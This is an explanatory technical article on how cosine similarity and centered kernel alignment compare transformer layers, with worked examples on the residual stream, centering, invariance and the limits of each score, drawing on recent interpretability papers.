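# Comparing transformer layers with CKA and cosine similarity: what the scores measure and what they miss

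## What is being compared when two layers are compared

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, passes a text through a stack of layers, often thirty or more. Each layer produces a table of numbers that represents the text at that stage. A layer similarity score reduces two of these tables to a single number. Researchers mostly use cosine similarity or centered kernel alignment (CKA). Cosine similarity measures whether each word's numbers point in the same direction at both layers. CKA measures whether words that resemble each other at one layer also resemble each other at the other.

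Much of what either score means depends on choices made before applying the formula, namely which vectors to put in the tables and which differences between the tables should count.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector for each one. The vector is a fixed-length list of numbers. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models* (Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues, 2025) examines four models, including Llama 3 8B, each with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers.

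Each layer has an attention block and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block, which is a small feed-forward network. Attention moves information between positions. In models that predict the next token, a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. The MLP block processes each position separately (*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, 2026).

Neither block overwrites the token's vector. It reads the vector, computes something from it and adds the result. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. Sakajo, Hudi and colleagues (2026), in *StructLens*, write the update for a whole layer as

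$$H^{(\ell+1)} = H^{(\ell)} + f^{(\ell+1)}(H^{(\ell)}),$$

where $H^{(\ell)}$ holds the vectors of all tokens after layer $\ell$ and $f$ stands for the two blocks together. In words, the new state is the old state plus the output. Suppose a token has the vector (1, 2), attention adds (0, 1) and the MLP block then adds (1, −1). The token leaves the layer as (2, 2). Unrolled over the stack, the state after layer 20 is the starting vector plus everything that twenty layers have added to it.

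The plain sum is the right picture for most models in the literature on layer similarity, with some qualifications. Blocks read a normalised copy of the stream, a detail that *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, leaves out of its equations as an approximation. The Pythia models add the attention and MLP outputs in parallel, while Llama adds one and then the other. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) describes some newer designs that replace the fixed sum with learned weights over earlier outputs.

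Each block adds its output to the residual stream, and only vectors of equal length can be added, so every layer of a model has the same width. The layers also share a coordinate system. Entry 17 of a token's vector at layer 30 is entry 17 at layer 3 plus whatever the blocks in between added to it. Elhage and colleagues write that information stays in the stream unless a later layer actively deletes it. The shared width and coordinates make it meaningful to compare a token's vectors at two layers entry by entry.

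Two separately trained models do not share a coordinate system. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating a model's whole residual stream, along with every weight matrix that touches it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged, so in theory the axes are arbitrary. However, Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* reports that individual coordinates do carry special significance in practice. It provisionally attributes this to Adam, the standard training algorithm, which rescales each coordinate separately. The finding makes little difference when comparing layers within one model, because they use the same axes, and it doesn't give two models a common set of axes.

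Some studies, such as *Tending Towards Stability* (Diehl Martinez, Lesci and Buttery, 2024), measure something different by comparing the outputs of individual blocks instead of the residual stream. The stream's states after layers 20 and 21 share the starting vector and the outputs of the first twenty layers, so they tend to look alike even if layer 21 wrote something entirely new. In *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026) compare these accumulated states because later layers receive them, but warn that the similarity comes partly from adding each layer's output to the same running sum.

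### The representation matrix and its rows

Both scores compare representation matrices, which have one row per item and one column per feature. Comparing two layers requires a matrix from each, with the same items in the same row order. The formulas work for any kind of item, but how to interpret the scores depends a good deal on which kind is used.

Sakajo and colleagues take all the tokens of one input as the rows. Comparing two layers then shows whether the relative distances between those tokens change with depth.

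The common alternative is to keep only the last token of each input and use many inputs. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) does this because the model answers from the last token of the prompt. In *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, Schulte and Rügamer (2026) use 10,000 prompts and add that only the last token can draw on the entire input. The resulting matrix shows how the model arranges whole texts relative to one another, but not how it arranges the tokens within each text.

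Pooling also gives one row per text, by averaging all the text's token vectors. Gahtan and colleagues pooled 10,000 passages this way, and their results show that the scores can depend heavily on how the tokens are averaged. They condensed each model's CKA scores into an "effective depth", roughly the number of distinguishable states the stream passes through, and compared it with the value expected if every layer's output were unrelated to the others. Of sixteen models, only Gemma-3-12b exceeded that reference, by 17.6%. Rescaling every token vector to the same length before averaging moved it well below the reference, like the rest. Without rescaling, the longest vectors get the most weight in the average, and in several of these models the first token's vector is extremely long.

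A fourth option is to stack every token of every text into one tall matrix, as Lee, Yu and colleagues (2026) did in *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models*. A single score then reflects both differences between texts and differences within them.

The choice of rows can even reverse a finding. Viswanathan and colleagues estimated intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of directions needed to describe a cloud of points, and then shuffled the tokens of their prompts. With the 1,024 tokens of one prompt as rows, shuffling raised the estimate. Earlier work that used the last tokens of many prompts had found that shuffling lowered it. The estimates are also typically around 10 for tokens within a prompt and around 40 for last tokens across prompts. Schulte and Rügamer dispute that such estimates track the true dimension at all, but even if they don't, the effect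 of shuffling on the estimates still reversed. Layer similarity is a different quantity, but it is computed from the same matrices, and there is no reason to expect a score over tokens to match a score over texts.

The tokens of one prompt are also not statistically independent, because attention makes each token's state depend on the states at earlier positions. Gahtan and colleagues prove that CKA estimates converge to a true population value as the number of rows grows, but their proof assumes independent inputs. Passages drawn at random come close to meeting that assumption, but 1,024 tokens from one prompt don't amount to 1,024 independent samples. A score over a single prompt is best read as an exact description of that prompt. Generalizing to other text requires repeating the measurement over many prompts and treating the prompts as the sample, as Viswanathan and colleagues did with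 2,244 prompts.

### Gram matrix, centering, invariance

In a model whose stream is two numbers wide, the tokens "river", "bank" and "loan" might have the vectors (1, 2), (3, 2) and (2, 5) at some layer. These vectors are the rows of the representation matrix $X$, and the Gram matrix $XX^\top$ contains the dot product of every pair of rows. The entry for "river" and "bank" is 1×3 + 2×2 = 7. A large positive entry means that the two vectors are long, point the same way, or both.

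Centering comes before this step. It subtracts the average vector, here (2, 3), from every row, which leaves (−1, −1), (1, −1) and (0, 2). The entries of the Gram matrix change completely:

| Pair | Dot product before centering | Dot product after centering |
|---|---|---|
| river, river | 5 | 2 |
| bank, bank | 13 | 2 |
| loan, loan | 29 | 4 |
| river, bank | 7 | 0 |
| river, loan | 12 | −2 |
| bank, loan | 16 | −2 |

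Before centering, all three tokens seem related, "bank" and "loan" most of all. After centering, "loan" points away from the other two. The raw numbers mostly reflected how far the whole group sits from the origin. If some layer added (10, 0) to every token, the raw entry for "river" and "bank" would jump from 7 to 147, while the centered entry would stay at 0. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021) gives the intuitive reason for centering, which is that it removes the effect of moving all points together. However, each centered vector describes a token's position relative to the average row, so the Gram matrix depends on which tokens are in the table. Removing "loan" would change the centered vectors of the remaining two.

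The Gram matrix has one row and one column per token, however wide the layer is. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) use this property in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, the paper that brought CKA into wide use for neural networks. They first measure how similar the items are to each other within each layer, then compare the two tables of similarities, so the features of the two layers don't have to correspond.

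A score is invariant to a change if making that change does not alter the score. The centered Gram matrix, for example, is invariant to shifting all the points. In their survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) list six kinds of change: reordering the features, rotating or reflecting the whole cloud of points, scaling it uniformly, shifting it, applying any invertible linear map, and applying such a map plus a shift. Existing scores are invariant to different combinations of these. The survey also notes that a score cannot distinguish two representations that differ only by a change to which it is invariant.

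Rotation matters most for comparing layers. Rotating the three token vectors by ninety degrees gives (−2, 1), (−2, 3) and (−5, 2). The dot products between tokens stay the same, so the dot product of "river" and "bank" is still 7, and a score based on Gram matrices shows a perfect match. But each token's new vector is at a right angle to its old one, so the token-by-token cosine similarity is zero.

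Whether a similarity score should ignore rotation depends on the use. The relative orientation of two separately trained models is arbitrary, so a score that changed under rotation would reflect that arbitrary difference. Within one model, later blocks read the residual stream through fixed weights, so rotating the stream halfway up the stack would change their input, and a rotation-invariant score would miss the change.

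A similarity score can ignore too many differences between layers. Stretching and shearing can turn any two vectors in the plane that don't lie on one line into any other such pair, so a score invariant to all invertible linear maps would be the same for all such pairs. Kornblith and colleagues prove that when a layer is at least as wide as the number of rows (here, tokens), such a score is the same for every full-rank representation. This applies to a 1,024-token prompt in a residual stream 4,096 wide. For this reason, and because the relative size of directions is real information that networks trained from different random starts reproduce, they require invariance only to rotation and uniform scaling.

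### Why people compare layers

One reason to compare layers is to save computation. If the stream looks nearly the same before and after a layer, the model might be able to run without that layer. Sakajo and colleagues name cosine similarity as an established tool for finding such redundancy. Whether a high score justifies removing a layer is a separate question, and Gahtan and colleagues say that their own measure is not a pruning method.

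Others look for stages of processing, meaning runs of neighbouring layers that belong together. Lee and colleagues computed CKA between sites inside the attention and MLP blocks of a base model, did the same for a version trained to reason, and reduced each table of scores to one position per site along a single axis. Positions shifted most between the two versions within a span of 15 to 35% of the layers, depending on the model. They then copied the weights of that span into a sibling model trained to follow instructions. Averaged over six models, accuracy rose by 3.2 to 5.1 percentage points on three sets of mathematics problems, though two models got worse on one set. Spans of equal width chosen from the raw change in CKA profiles did worse in all 18 comparisons, so the usefulness of the scores depended on how they were summarised.

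CKA became known for matching layers across networks. Kornblith and colleagues trained networks of the same design from different random starts, and CKA correctly identified which layers corresponded where earlier scores failed. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) uses CKA to compare networks of different sizes, partly because neurons in different layers are not aligned with each other. The residual stream reduces this problem between layers of the same transformer, but not between layers of different transformers. CKA can also compare a layer with itself at different points in training. Diehl Martinez and colleagues compared each layer's outputs during training with its outputs at the end. A fifth of the way through, the MLP outputs of a model with 2.8 billion parameters already scored about 0.8 on average, compared with about 0.5 in models with 70 and 160 million.

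These uses require different information from a score. Someone hoping to skip a layer needs to know whether the layers above would still receive much the same vector for each token. For matching layers and identifying stages, the arrangement of the items relative to one another matters, and the individual vectors can change as long as that arrangement is preserved. Sakajo and colleagues argue that the usual methods don't capture arrangement well. Because these methods compare vectors at corresponding positions, they capture "local pairwise relationships" but miss how the tokens of a layer relate as a whole. The criticism is directed at cosine similarity in particular, but it raises a question for CKA as well, since CKA also relies on pairwise dot products. It remains unclear what a single number between two layers can tell us about how the tokens are arranged in each.

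## Cosine similarity between layers

Position-wise cosine similarity follows one token up the stack and measures how far its vector turns between two layers. For token $i$ at layers $\ell$ and $m$ it is

$$c_i(\ell,m)=\frac{h_i^{(\ell)}\cdot h_i^{(m)}}{\|h_i^{(\ell)}\|\,\|h_i^{(m)}\|},$$

the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. The value is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they form a right angle and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The token that earlier entered a layer as (1, 2) and left it as (2, 2) has a dot product of 6 and lengths of √5 and √8. Its cosine is 0.949, a turn of about 18 degrees.

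The score for a pair of layers is the average of $c_i$ over all tokens, so every token has equal weight, however long its vector. *The hidden graphs behind residual connections*, a 2026 blog post, instead adds up the dot products of all tokens and then divides once. Long vectors then count for more, and a single outlier token can determine most of the result.

Neither version detects a change in length alone. This may matter little, because most current models normalise the stream before each block reads it. As *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) explains, a block's computation therefore depends far more on a vector's direction than on its scale. Sakajo and colleagues, however, compare the tokens of a layer by distance in their own method, because they hold that magnitude carries meaningful information. Length still affects the cosine score indirectly, because an update of a given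 size generally turns a long vector less than a short one.

### What one update does to the score

Suppose a block adds the vector $u$ to a token's vector $h$. Let $r$ be the length of $u$ relative to $h$, and $t$ the angle between them. The dot product of the old and new vectors is $\|h\|^2(1+r\cos t)$, and the new vector has length $\|h\|\sqrt{1+2r\cos t+r^2}$. Dividing the dot product by the two lengths gives

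$$\text{cosine}=\frac{1+r\cos t}{\sqrt{1+2r\cos t+r^2}}.$$

The formula also covers layers that are further apart, if $u$ stands for the sum of everything the blocks in between have added.

If a block adds an output 0.3 times as long as the stream vector and at a right angle to it, the cosine similarity between the stream before and after the block is 1/√1.09, or 0.958. For an output $r$ times as long as the stream, with $r$ below 1, the lowest possible score at any angle is $\sqrt{1-r^2}$, which is 0.954 for $r = 0.3$. An output in the same direction as the stream leaves the score at exactly 1, even if it doubles the vector's length.

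For small outputs, the score falls below 1 by roughly $\tfrac12 r^2\sin^2 t$. Because $r$ is squared, an output a third as long lowers the score about a ninth as much. At a right angle, the score is 0.96 for $r$ = 0.3 and 0.995 for $r$ = 0.1. These scores look almost alike on a heatmap, even though the relative lengths of the outputs differ threefold.

### Longer streams, higher scores

The ratio $r$ depends on the stream as well as on the block. For example, a token might start with a vector of length 1 and pass through blocks that each add a vector of length 1 at a right angle to everything already in the stream. By Pythagoras's theorem, the stream then has length $\sqrt{n}$ at the input to the $n$th block, and the score across that block is $\sqrt{n/(n+1)}$.

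| Block | Stream length before the block | Relative output length $r$ | Cosine across the block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.707 |
| 5th | 2.24 | 0.45 | 0.913 |
| 10th | 3.16 | 0.32 | 0.953 |
| 30th | 5.48 | 0.18 | 0.984 |

Later blocks appear to do almost nothing, even though each block adds the same amount of entirely new material. Gahtan and colleagues derive a similar result for their effective depth. With $L$ layers, the reference value for unrelated updates is $2L/(L+1)$, which stays below 2 at any depth. The Pythia models fall 23 to 28% below it and the OLMo-2 models 40 to 41%, so accumulation is only part of the explanation. They attribute most of the remaining gap to updates that resemble one another, and don't take it as evidence that the model leaves its depth unused.

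In practice, the stream does lengthen, often by several orders of magnitude between the input embeddings and the final layers, according to *LayerRoPE* (Srivastava and Kanan, 2026). *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) reports smaller factors over the range of layers it analysed: 4.3 for GPT-2 small, 1.5 for Gemma-2-2B and 4.4 for Qwen3-8B-Base. The corresponding growth factors per layer are 1.111, 1.077 and 1.326. If the updates were at right angles to the stream, the cosine between a layer's input and output would be one divided by the per-layer factor, or about 0.90, 0.93 and 0.75. Growth also depends on the model's architecture. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) tests an architecture that adds each update at a right angle to the stream and in a controlled amount. In one configuration, its stream was about 120 times shorter than the ordinary model's.

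A longer stream raises the score only if the blocks' outputs grow more slowly than the stream. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, explain why this tends to happen. Because each block reads a normalised input, all blocks start training with outputs of about the same expected length. Later blocks could learn larger weights to compensate, but weight decay, a standard training penalty on large weights, discourages this.

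Csordás and colleagues measured both quantities in the formula in Llama 3.1 70B, using ten grade-school mathematics problems. The relative length of the layers' outputs stayed fairly steady through the first half of the model, dropped sharply near the middle and rose again only in the last few layers. The cosine between output and stream changed sign at about the same depth as the drop. After a short early phase of mostly positive values, it was negative for most layers in the first half, which the researchers interpret as erasing features, and it became positive from the middle on. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) extends the measurement to more models and uses the depth at which the sign changes as an estimate of effective depth. Shorter outputs and positive cosines both raise the score, so under the formula, adjacent layers in the upper half of such a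 model should have high scores.

Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, observed the combined effect in Llama 3.1 8B. They recorded the last token's vector for 1,000 text samples and found that the cosine between successive states rose with depth, meaning that the vector's direction changed less at each step. But the vector also moved farther per step, with the steepest increase in the final third of the model. Someone who looked only at the cosine would wrongly conclude that the late layers change the vector least.

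### The part that all tokens share

Besides length, a component shared by every token's vector can produce a high score. For example, each vector might be the sum of a shared part of length 3 and a token-specific part of length 1 at a right angle to it. If the shared part is the same at two layers but the specific parts are unrelated, the dot product between the layers is 9 + 0, each squared length is 9 + 1, and the raw cosine is 9/10, or 0.9. Centering removes the shared part, and the cosine falls to 0.

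If the shared part is $k$ times as long as the specific part and the specific parts have cosine $c$, the raw score is $(k^2+c)/(k^2+1)$. When $k = 3$, a raw score of 0.95 corresponds to a cosine of only 0.5 between the specific parts. When $k = 10$, the raw score cannot fall below 0.98, even if every specific part reverses direction.

Raw cosine can also understate similarity. In the earlier example, a layer adds (10, 0) to every token, which moves "river" from (1, 2) to (11, 2). The raw cosine between these two vectors is 0.6, but the centered cosine is 1 because the tokens' positions relative to one another have not changed.

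Researchers disagree on whether to center representations before computing cosine similarity. Jiang, Zhou and Zhu (2024), in *Tracing Representation Progression*, subtract each layer's mean over all samples, which they mention in a footnote. Sakajo and colleagues use the raw vectors for their cosine baseline. *The hidden graphs behind residual connections* warns that the component shared across a layer can dominate raw cosine and recommends centered cosine or CKA instead. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) also centers first, following Mu and Viswanath (2018), who found that word embeddings have a strong common direction and a few others that reflect word frequency more than meaning. Because of this choice, one paper could report a cosine similarity of 0.9 between two layers where another would report 0.

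The size of the shared part can be estimated from a single layer. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) uses two measures: the average cosine between randomly paired vectors, and the length of the mean vector divided by the average length of the individual vectors. Both are near 1 when a common direction dominates. In the three-to-one example, they are about 0.9 and 0.95. The paper calls raw cosine unreliable for comparing code samples, the setting it studies, because of this common direction.

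High cosines between unrelated tokens mean that the vectors lie in a narrow cone, which is called anisotropy. *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (Meyer and Buys, 2026) measures anisotropy in nine Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, using 1,000 random token pairs per layer in each of 30 languages. Languages with little training data had higher cosines in most layers. In the final layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the rank correlation between the amount of training data and the cosine was −0.95.

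Meyer and Buys then trained the models further on ten African languages, with a penalty on high cosines. This lowered the average cosine in the final layer of Qwen3 8B by 0.691. An average over many random pairs can't fall much below zero, so the original average must have been about 0.69 or higher, a typical angle of 46 degrees or less. In Llama 3.1 8B the average fell by 0.202, which implies only that it started at about 0.2 or higher. A raw layer score could therefore differ between an isiZulu text and an English one only because the token vectors of one point in more similar directions.

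Average cosines can be much lower for the embeddings at the bottom of the stack. *LLaCO* (2026) compared 4,096 tokens per model with the rest of the vocabulary and found averages of only 0.016 to 0.030. But *Kronecker Embeddings* examined the embeddings of six large models and found that one, GPT-OSS-120B, was about 60 times as anisotropic as the next. *Sticking to the Mean* (2025) also reports higher averages across the vocabulary in models built to produce text embeddings, such as 0.42 for sentence-t5-base and 0.81 for instructor-large.

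Crowding can also change abruptly between neighbouring layers. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) found that the average cosine between randomly sampled words rose sharply at the second layer of every Llama model it tested, then declined. Crowding could be even more extreme in older models. *Lost in State Space* (2026) cites an average cosine of about 0.99, or an angle of about 8 degrees, between unrelated texts in BERT, an early transformer, when researchers average the token vectors of each text.

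*Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) argues that crowding may partly reflect the geometry of syntax and help models generalise. A high average cosine also does not prove that the tokens have little room. Meyer and Buys cite an argument by Rudman and colleagues that moving a whole cloud of points away from the origin raises the cosines without changing how evenly the cloud fills its dimensions. In that case, centering widens the cone again. Either way, the raw layer score partly measures the shared component.

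### Jiang and colleagues: cosine against CKA

Jiang and colleagues (ICLR 2025) make the main case for cosine similarity, arguing that it is a sufficient substitute for CKA inside a transformer. Their main test used DeiT-S, a 12-layer vision transformer with vectors of 384 numbers, trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 (60,000 small images in 10 classes) and ImageNet (about 1.2 million images in 1,000 classes). Each row was an image, represented by its class token, an extra token used to compute the model's prediction.

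When each layer was compared with the last one, CKA and cosine similarity followed the same trend on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The accuracy of the final classifier, applied directly to each earlier layer, followed it too. Comparing all pairs of layers by cosine similarity showed that the CIFAR-10 model's vectors changed a great deal in the first layers and little after that. On ImageNet, similarity fell quickly with the distance between layers, and vectors from layers far apart were almost orthogonal. The average cosines were nearly all non-negative, although a few individual images had negative ones.

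Jiang and colleagues attribute the agreement between the two scores to residual connections, which add each block's output to the stream. Because CKA ignores rotation and cosine similarity does not, the agreement implies that there is little rotation between layers. They also found that the stream was long compared with the blocks' outputs in the ImageNet model, so $r$ in the update formula was small.

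The control experiment used nine-layer MLPs trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with and without skip (residual) connections. With skip connections, CKA with the last layer followed accuracy, but without them it could be high where accuracy and cosine similarity were not. This is probably because layers without skip connections can rotate their features, and rotation does not affect CKA. The result supports the role attributed to residual connections, though in networks much smaller and simpler than a language model. The main experiment is less conclusive about rotation. Both scores fall with distance between layers, so a modest rotation that grows from layer to layer could lower cosine similarity further while the two trends still matched.

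The paper also gives a theorem that for three layers in order, $\ell_1<\ell_2<\ell_3$, the cosine similarity between the first and third is smaller than that between the second and third, so similarity rises steadily as two layers get closer. The theorem relies on a "geodesic curve assumption", that training with weight decay makes each vector travel in a straight line from its first state to its last. On a straight line that does not pass through the origin, the angle to the endpoint shrinks with every step, so the result follows from plane geometry. The proof also assumes that the first and last vectors have length 1.

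Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that real networks may satisfy the assumption only roughly. Fernando and Guitchounts found a curved path in Llama 3.1 8B, at least after reducing the vectors to a few dimensions. Steadily rising similarity is also weak evidence for a straight path. In the example of equal updates at right angles, the cosine between the states after $a$ and $b$ updates is $\sqrt{(a+1)/(b+1)}$ for $a<b$. This cosine also rises steadily as the layers get closer, even though the path turns at a right angle at every step.

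A second theorem shows that as a vector turns towards its final direction, the final classifier gives the correct class a higher probability. The proof assumes that images of one class have nearly identical final vectors, and that a vector keeps the same length from one layer to the next. The second assumption fits poorly with language models, where vector length has been measured to grow across layers. Training experiments suggest that similarity is more a by-product of useful features than a cause of them. When Jiang and colleagues trained directly for cosine similarity with the last layer, neither similarity nor accuracy improved much. Training the shared classifier on every layer's output raised both.

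Cosine similarity requires both vectors to be written in the same basis, or set of axes. This rules out using it directly between separately trained models, but the layers of one model share their axes. In support of this, Fernando and Guitchounts found that individual coordinates tended to keep their sign across layers, with correlations between successive states above 0.8 even early in the model.

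That answers the objection about axes, but Jiang and colleagues centered their vectors and used one token per image. Cosine and CKA can disagree on a language model's raw vectors for all the tokens of a text. Sakajo and colleagues ranked the layers of Qwen2.5 7B Instruct by how much each changes its input, following ShortGPT, which uses cosine to choose layers to remove. The three layers that changed their input least were 15, 16 and 17 by cosine, and 4, 25 and 27 by CKA.

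### What a high score guarantees about pairs of tokens

Each term in the raw score uses only one token's vectors at two layers, so no term relates token $i$ to a different token $j$. Centering brings in the other tokens only through their average. Sakajo and colleagues are therefore right, in the case of cosine similarity, that the score does not measure how a layer's tokens relate to one another.

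The missing information can be written out. Let $u_i$ be the direction of token $i$, and suppose every token turns by the same angle $a$, with $v_i$ as the direction of the turn, at a right angle to $u_i$. The new cosine between tokens $i$ and $j$ is

$$\cos^2\! a\,(u_i\cdot u_j)+\sin a\cos a\,(u_i\cdot v_j+v_i\cdot u_j)+\sin^2\! a\,(v_i\cdot v_j).$$

The layer score fixes $a$ but does not constrain the directions $v_i$ and $v_j$, which determine whether the two tokens move together or apart.

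If two token vectors lie 30 degrees apart in a plane and each turns by 18 degrees between two layers, the cosine similarity between the layers is 0.95 whichever way the vectors turn. The angle between the tokens stays at 30 degrees if they turn the same way, grows to 66 degrees if they turn away from each other, and shrinks to 6 degrees if they turn towards each other and cross.

A high cosine similarity for each token still limits how much the angles between tokens can change. Angles between directions obey the triangle inequality, so if token $i$ turns by $a$ and token $j$ by $b$, the angle between them changes by at most $a+b$. If each token has a cosine of 0.95, the limit is 36 degrees. At 0.99 it is 16 degrees, and at 0.999 about 5. The arrangement of tokens is therefore nearly preserved when every token's score is very close to 1. A high average is not enough, because an average of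 0.95 over 100 tokens can also come from 95 tokens that keep their direction and five that turn by a right angle.

Preserving the order of a token's neighbours requires a higher cosine similarity between layers than roughly preserving its angles to them. If each token has a cosine of 0.95 between layers, token $i$ can turn away from $j$ and towards $k$ while $j$ and $k$ also move, closing a gap of up to 72 degrees between the two angles. The gaps are far smaller than that in a crowded layer. If the average cosine between tokens is 0.69, for example, the typical angle is only 46 degrees. To guarantee the order of two neighbours whose angles to a token differ by 5 degrees, each of the three tokens would need a cosine of about 0.9998 between layers.

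Spreading the tokens out doesn't solve the problem, because most pairs of spread-out vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular. In the embeddings that *LLaCO* measured, at least 94.8% of pairs were within 6 degrees of a right angle. Even between a token and its closest neighbour, the average cosine was only 0.23 to 0.49 depending on the model, which corresponds to an angle of about 60 to 77 degrees.

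These are worst cases, and ordinary updates may change the order of neighbours much less. If the token vectors turned in unrelated directions, the last three dot products in the formula would be close to zero. Every cosine between tokens would then shrink by about the same factor (0.90 at a score of 0.95), and the order of neighbours would stay mostly the same. Large-scale reordering requires each vector to turn in a way that depends on the other tokens. Attention can cause this because it adds information from other tokens to each token's vector.

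## Centered kernel alignment

CKA starts with the relations between different tokens at the same layer, which position-wise cosine similarity does not measure. It never directly compares a token's vector at one layer with its vector at the other.

Linear CKA, the usual version, measures the relation between two tokens by the dot product of their vectors. Let $X$ and $Y$ be the representation matrices of two layers, with the same $n$ tokens as rows. The first step is to compute the Gram matrices $K=XX^\top$ and $L=YY^\top$, and the second is to center both. The last step treats each centered matrix as one long list of $n^2$ numbers and takes the cosine between the two lists:

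$$\text{CKA}=\frac{\langle K_c,L_c\rangle}{\|K_c\|\,\|L_c\|}.$$

The angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. The double bars mean the square root of the sum of squared entries.

### Three tokens by hand

Suppose the stream is only one number wide. Three tokens have the values 1, 0 and −1 at one layer and 2, −1 and −1 at another. Both lists add up to zero, so they need no further centering. The Gram matrices are

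$$K=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&-1\\0&0&0\\-1&0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad L=\begin{pmatrix}4&-2&-2\\-2&1&1\\-2&1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The products of matching entries add up to 4 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 9. The squared entries add up to 4 in the first matrix and 36 in the second, so the lengths are 2 and 6. CKA is 9/(2 × 6), or 0.75.

The ordinary correlation between the two lists of values is 3/√12, or 0.866, and its square is 0.75, the same as the CKA score. CKA always equals the squared correlation when each layer has one feature. The entry for tokens $i$ and $j$ is $x_ix_j$ in one matrix and $y_iy_j$ in the other, so the sum of their products over all pairs is $(\sum_i x_iy_i)^2$. Because of the square, flipping the sign of every value at one layer leaves the score unchanged. The square also makes CKA values look lower than the correlations behind them. For example, a CKA of 0.5 corresponds to a correlation of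 0.71.

CKA is the cosine similarity between two centered Gram matrices, so the earlier formula for one update applies with these matrices in place of vectors. CKA scores therefore cluster near 1 for small changes, just as cosine scores do.

### HSIC and the feature form

Most papers define CKA through the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion, or HSIC. With the centering matrix $H=I-\tfrac1n\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top$, which subtracts the average when multiplied with a table, the definitions are

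$$\text{HSIC}(K,L)=\frac{\operatorname{tr}(KHLH)}{(n-1)^2},\qquad \text{CKA}=\frac{\text{HSIC}(K,L)}{\sqrt{\text{HSIC}(K,K)\,\text{HSIC}(L,L)}}.$$

The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. For two symmetric matrices, the trace of their product equals the sum of the products of matching entries, so HSIC is the numerator of the cosine fraction divided by $(n-1)^2$. Centering both Gram matrices fully would put four copies of $H$ in the formula, but two are enough because centering a second time changes nothing. *SOTAlign* (Roschmann, Krzakala and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof. In the three-token example, HSIC is 9/4 between the two layers, and 1 and 9 for each layer with itself, which again gives 0.75.

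Gretton and colleagues proposed HSIC in 2005 as a test of statistical independence. Kornblith and colleagues note that a value of zero implies independence for universal kernels, a class that does not include the plain dot product, so the name can mislead in the linear case. Linear CKA detects only linear relations. If the three tokens had the values 1, 0, −1 at one layer and 1, −2, 1 at the other, linear CKA would be 0, even though each second value follows exactly from the first ($y=3x^2-2$).

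A kernel is a function that scores the similarity of two vectors, and HSIC can use kernels other than the dot product. The main alternative is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, $\exp(-d^2/2\sigma^2)$, where $d$ is the distance between two tokens and $\sigma$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. Kornblith and colleagues set $\sigma$ to a fraction of the median distance. A small fraction makes the score depend mostly on near neighbours.

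Linear CKA has a second form that uses features instead of tokens. For centered $X$ and $Y$,

$$\text{CKA}=\frac{\|Y^\top X\|^2}{\|X^\top X\|\,\|Y^\top Y\|}.$$

Each entry of $Y^\top X$ is the covariance over the tokens between one feature of the second layer and one feature of the first, multiplied by $n-1$. The two forms agree because they add up the same products in a different order. Multiplying the dot products of tokens $i$ and $j$ at the two layers gives a sum of terms $x_{ia}x_{ja}y_{ib}y_{jb}$ over all features $a$ and $b$. Summing over the tokens first gives $(\sum_i x_{ia}y_{ib})^2$ for each $a$ and $b$, which is a squared entry of $Y^\top X$. In the three-token example, $Y^\top X$ is the single number 3, and its square is the 9 found above.

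Measuring whether the same tokens resemble each other at both layers therefore gives the same score as measuring how strongly the two layers' features covary. The choice between the two forms depends on memory. For 100,000 tokens in a stream 4,096 wide, the Gram matrix has 10 billion entries, while the feature matrix has about 17 million. For a single prompt of 1,024 tokens, the Gram matrix is smaller.

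### Which changes leave CKA unaltered

Rotating a layer's vectors multiplies $X$ by a matrix $Q$ with $QQ^\top=I$. The new Gram matrix, $XQQ^\top X^\top$, equals $XX^\top$, so CKA doesn't change. Reflecting the vectors or reordering the features also multiplies $X$ by such a $Q$. Multiplying every vector by a constant $a$ multiplies the Gram matrix by $a^2$, which cancels between the numerator and denominator of CKA. CKA therefore stays the same when the residual stream grows, if all centered vectors grow by the same factor.

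Stretching some directions more than others changes the CKA score. If one layer places four tokens at the corners of a square, (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), its CKA with an identical layer is 1. If the second layer instead multiplies the first coordinate by 3, CKA drops to 0.78, and multiplying by 10 lowers it to 0.71. These stretches are invertible linear maps, since dividing by the same number undoes them, so CKA is not invariant to invertible linear maps in general.

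*Ablate and Rescue* (Peng, Rai and colleagues, 2026) wrongly describes CKA as "invariant to invertible linear transformations", citing Kornblith and colleagues, who list it as lacking that property. The paper uses CKA to compare four parallel residual streams in an experimental language model with 781 million parameters. Two streams can have a low CKA even when one holds the same information as the other in stretched form. If CKA had the claimed invariance, a low score would prove that no invertible linear map turns one stream into the other. The mistake has little effect on the paper's main conclusions, which rest on switching streams off and restoring them.

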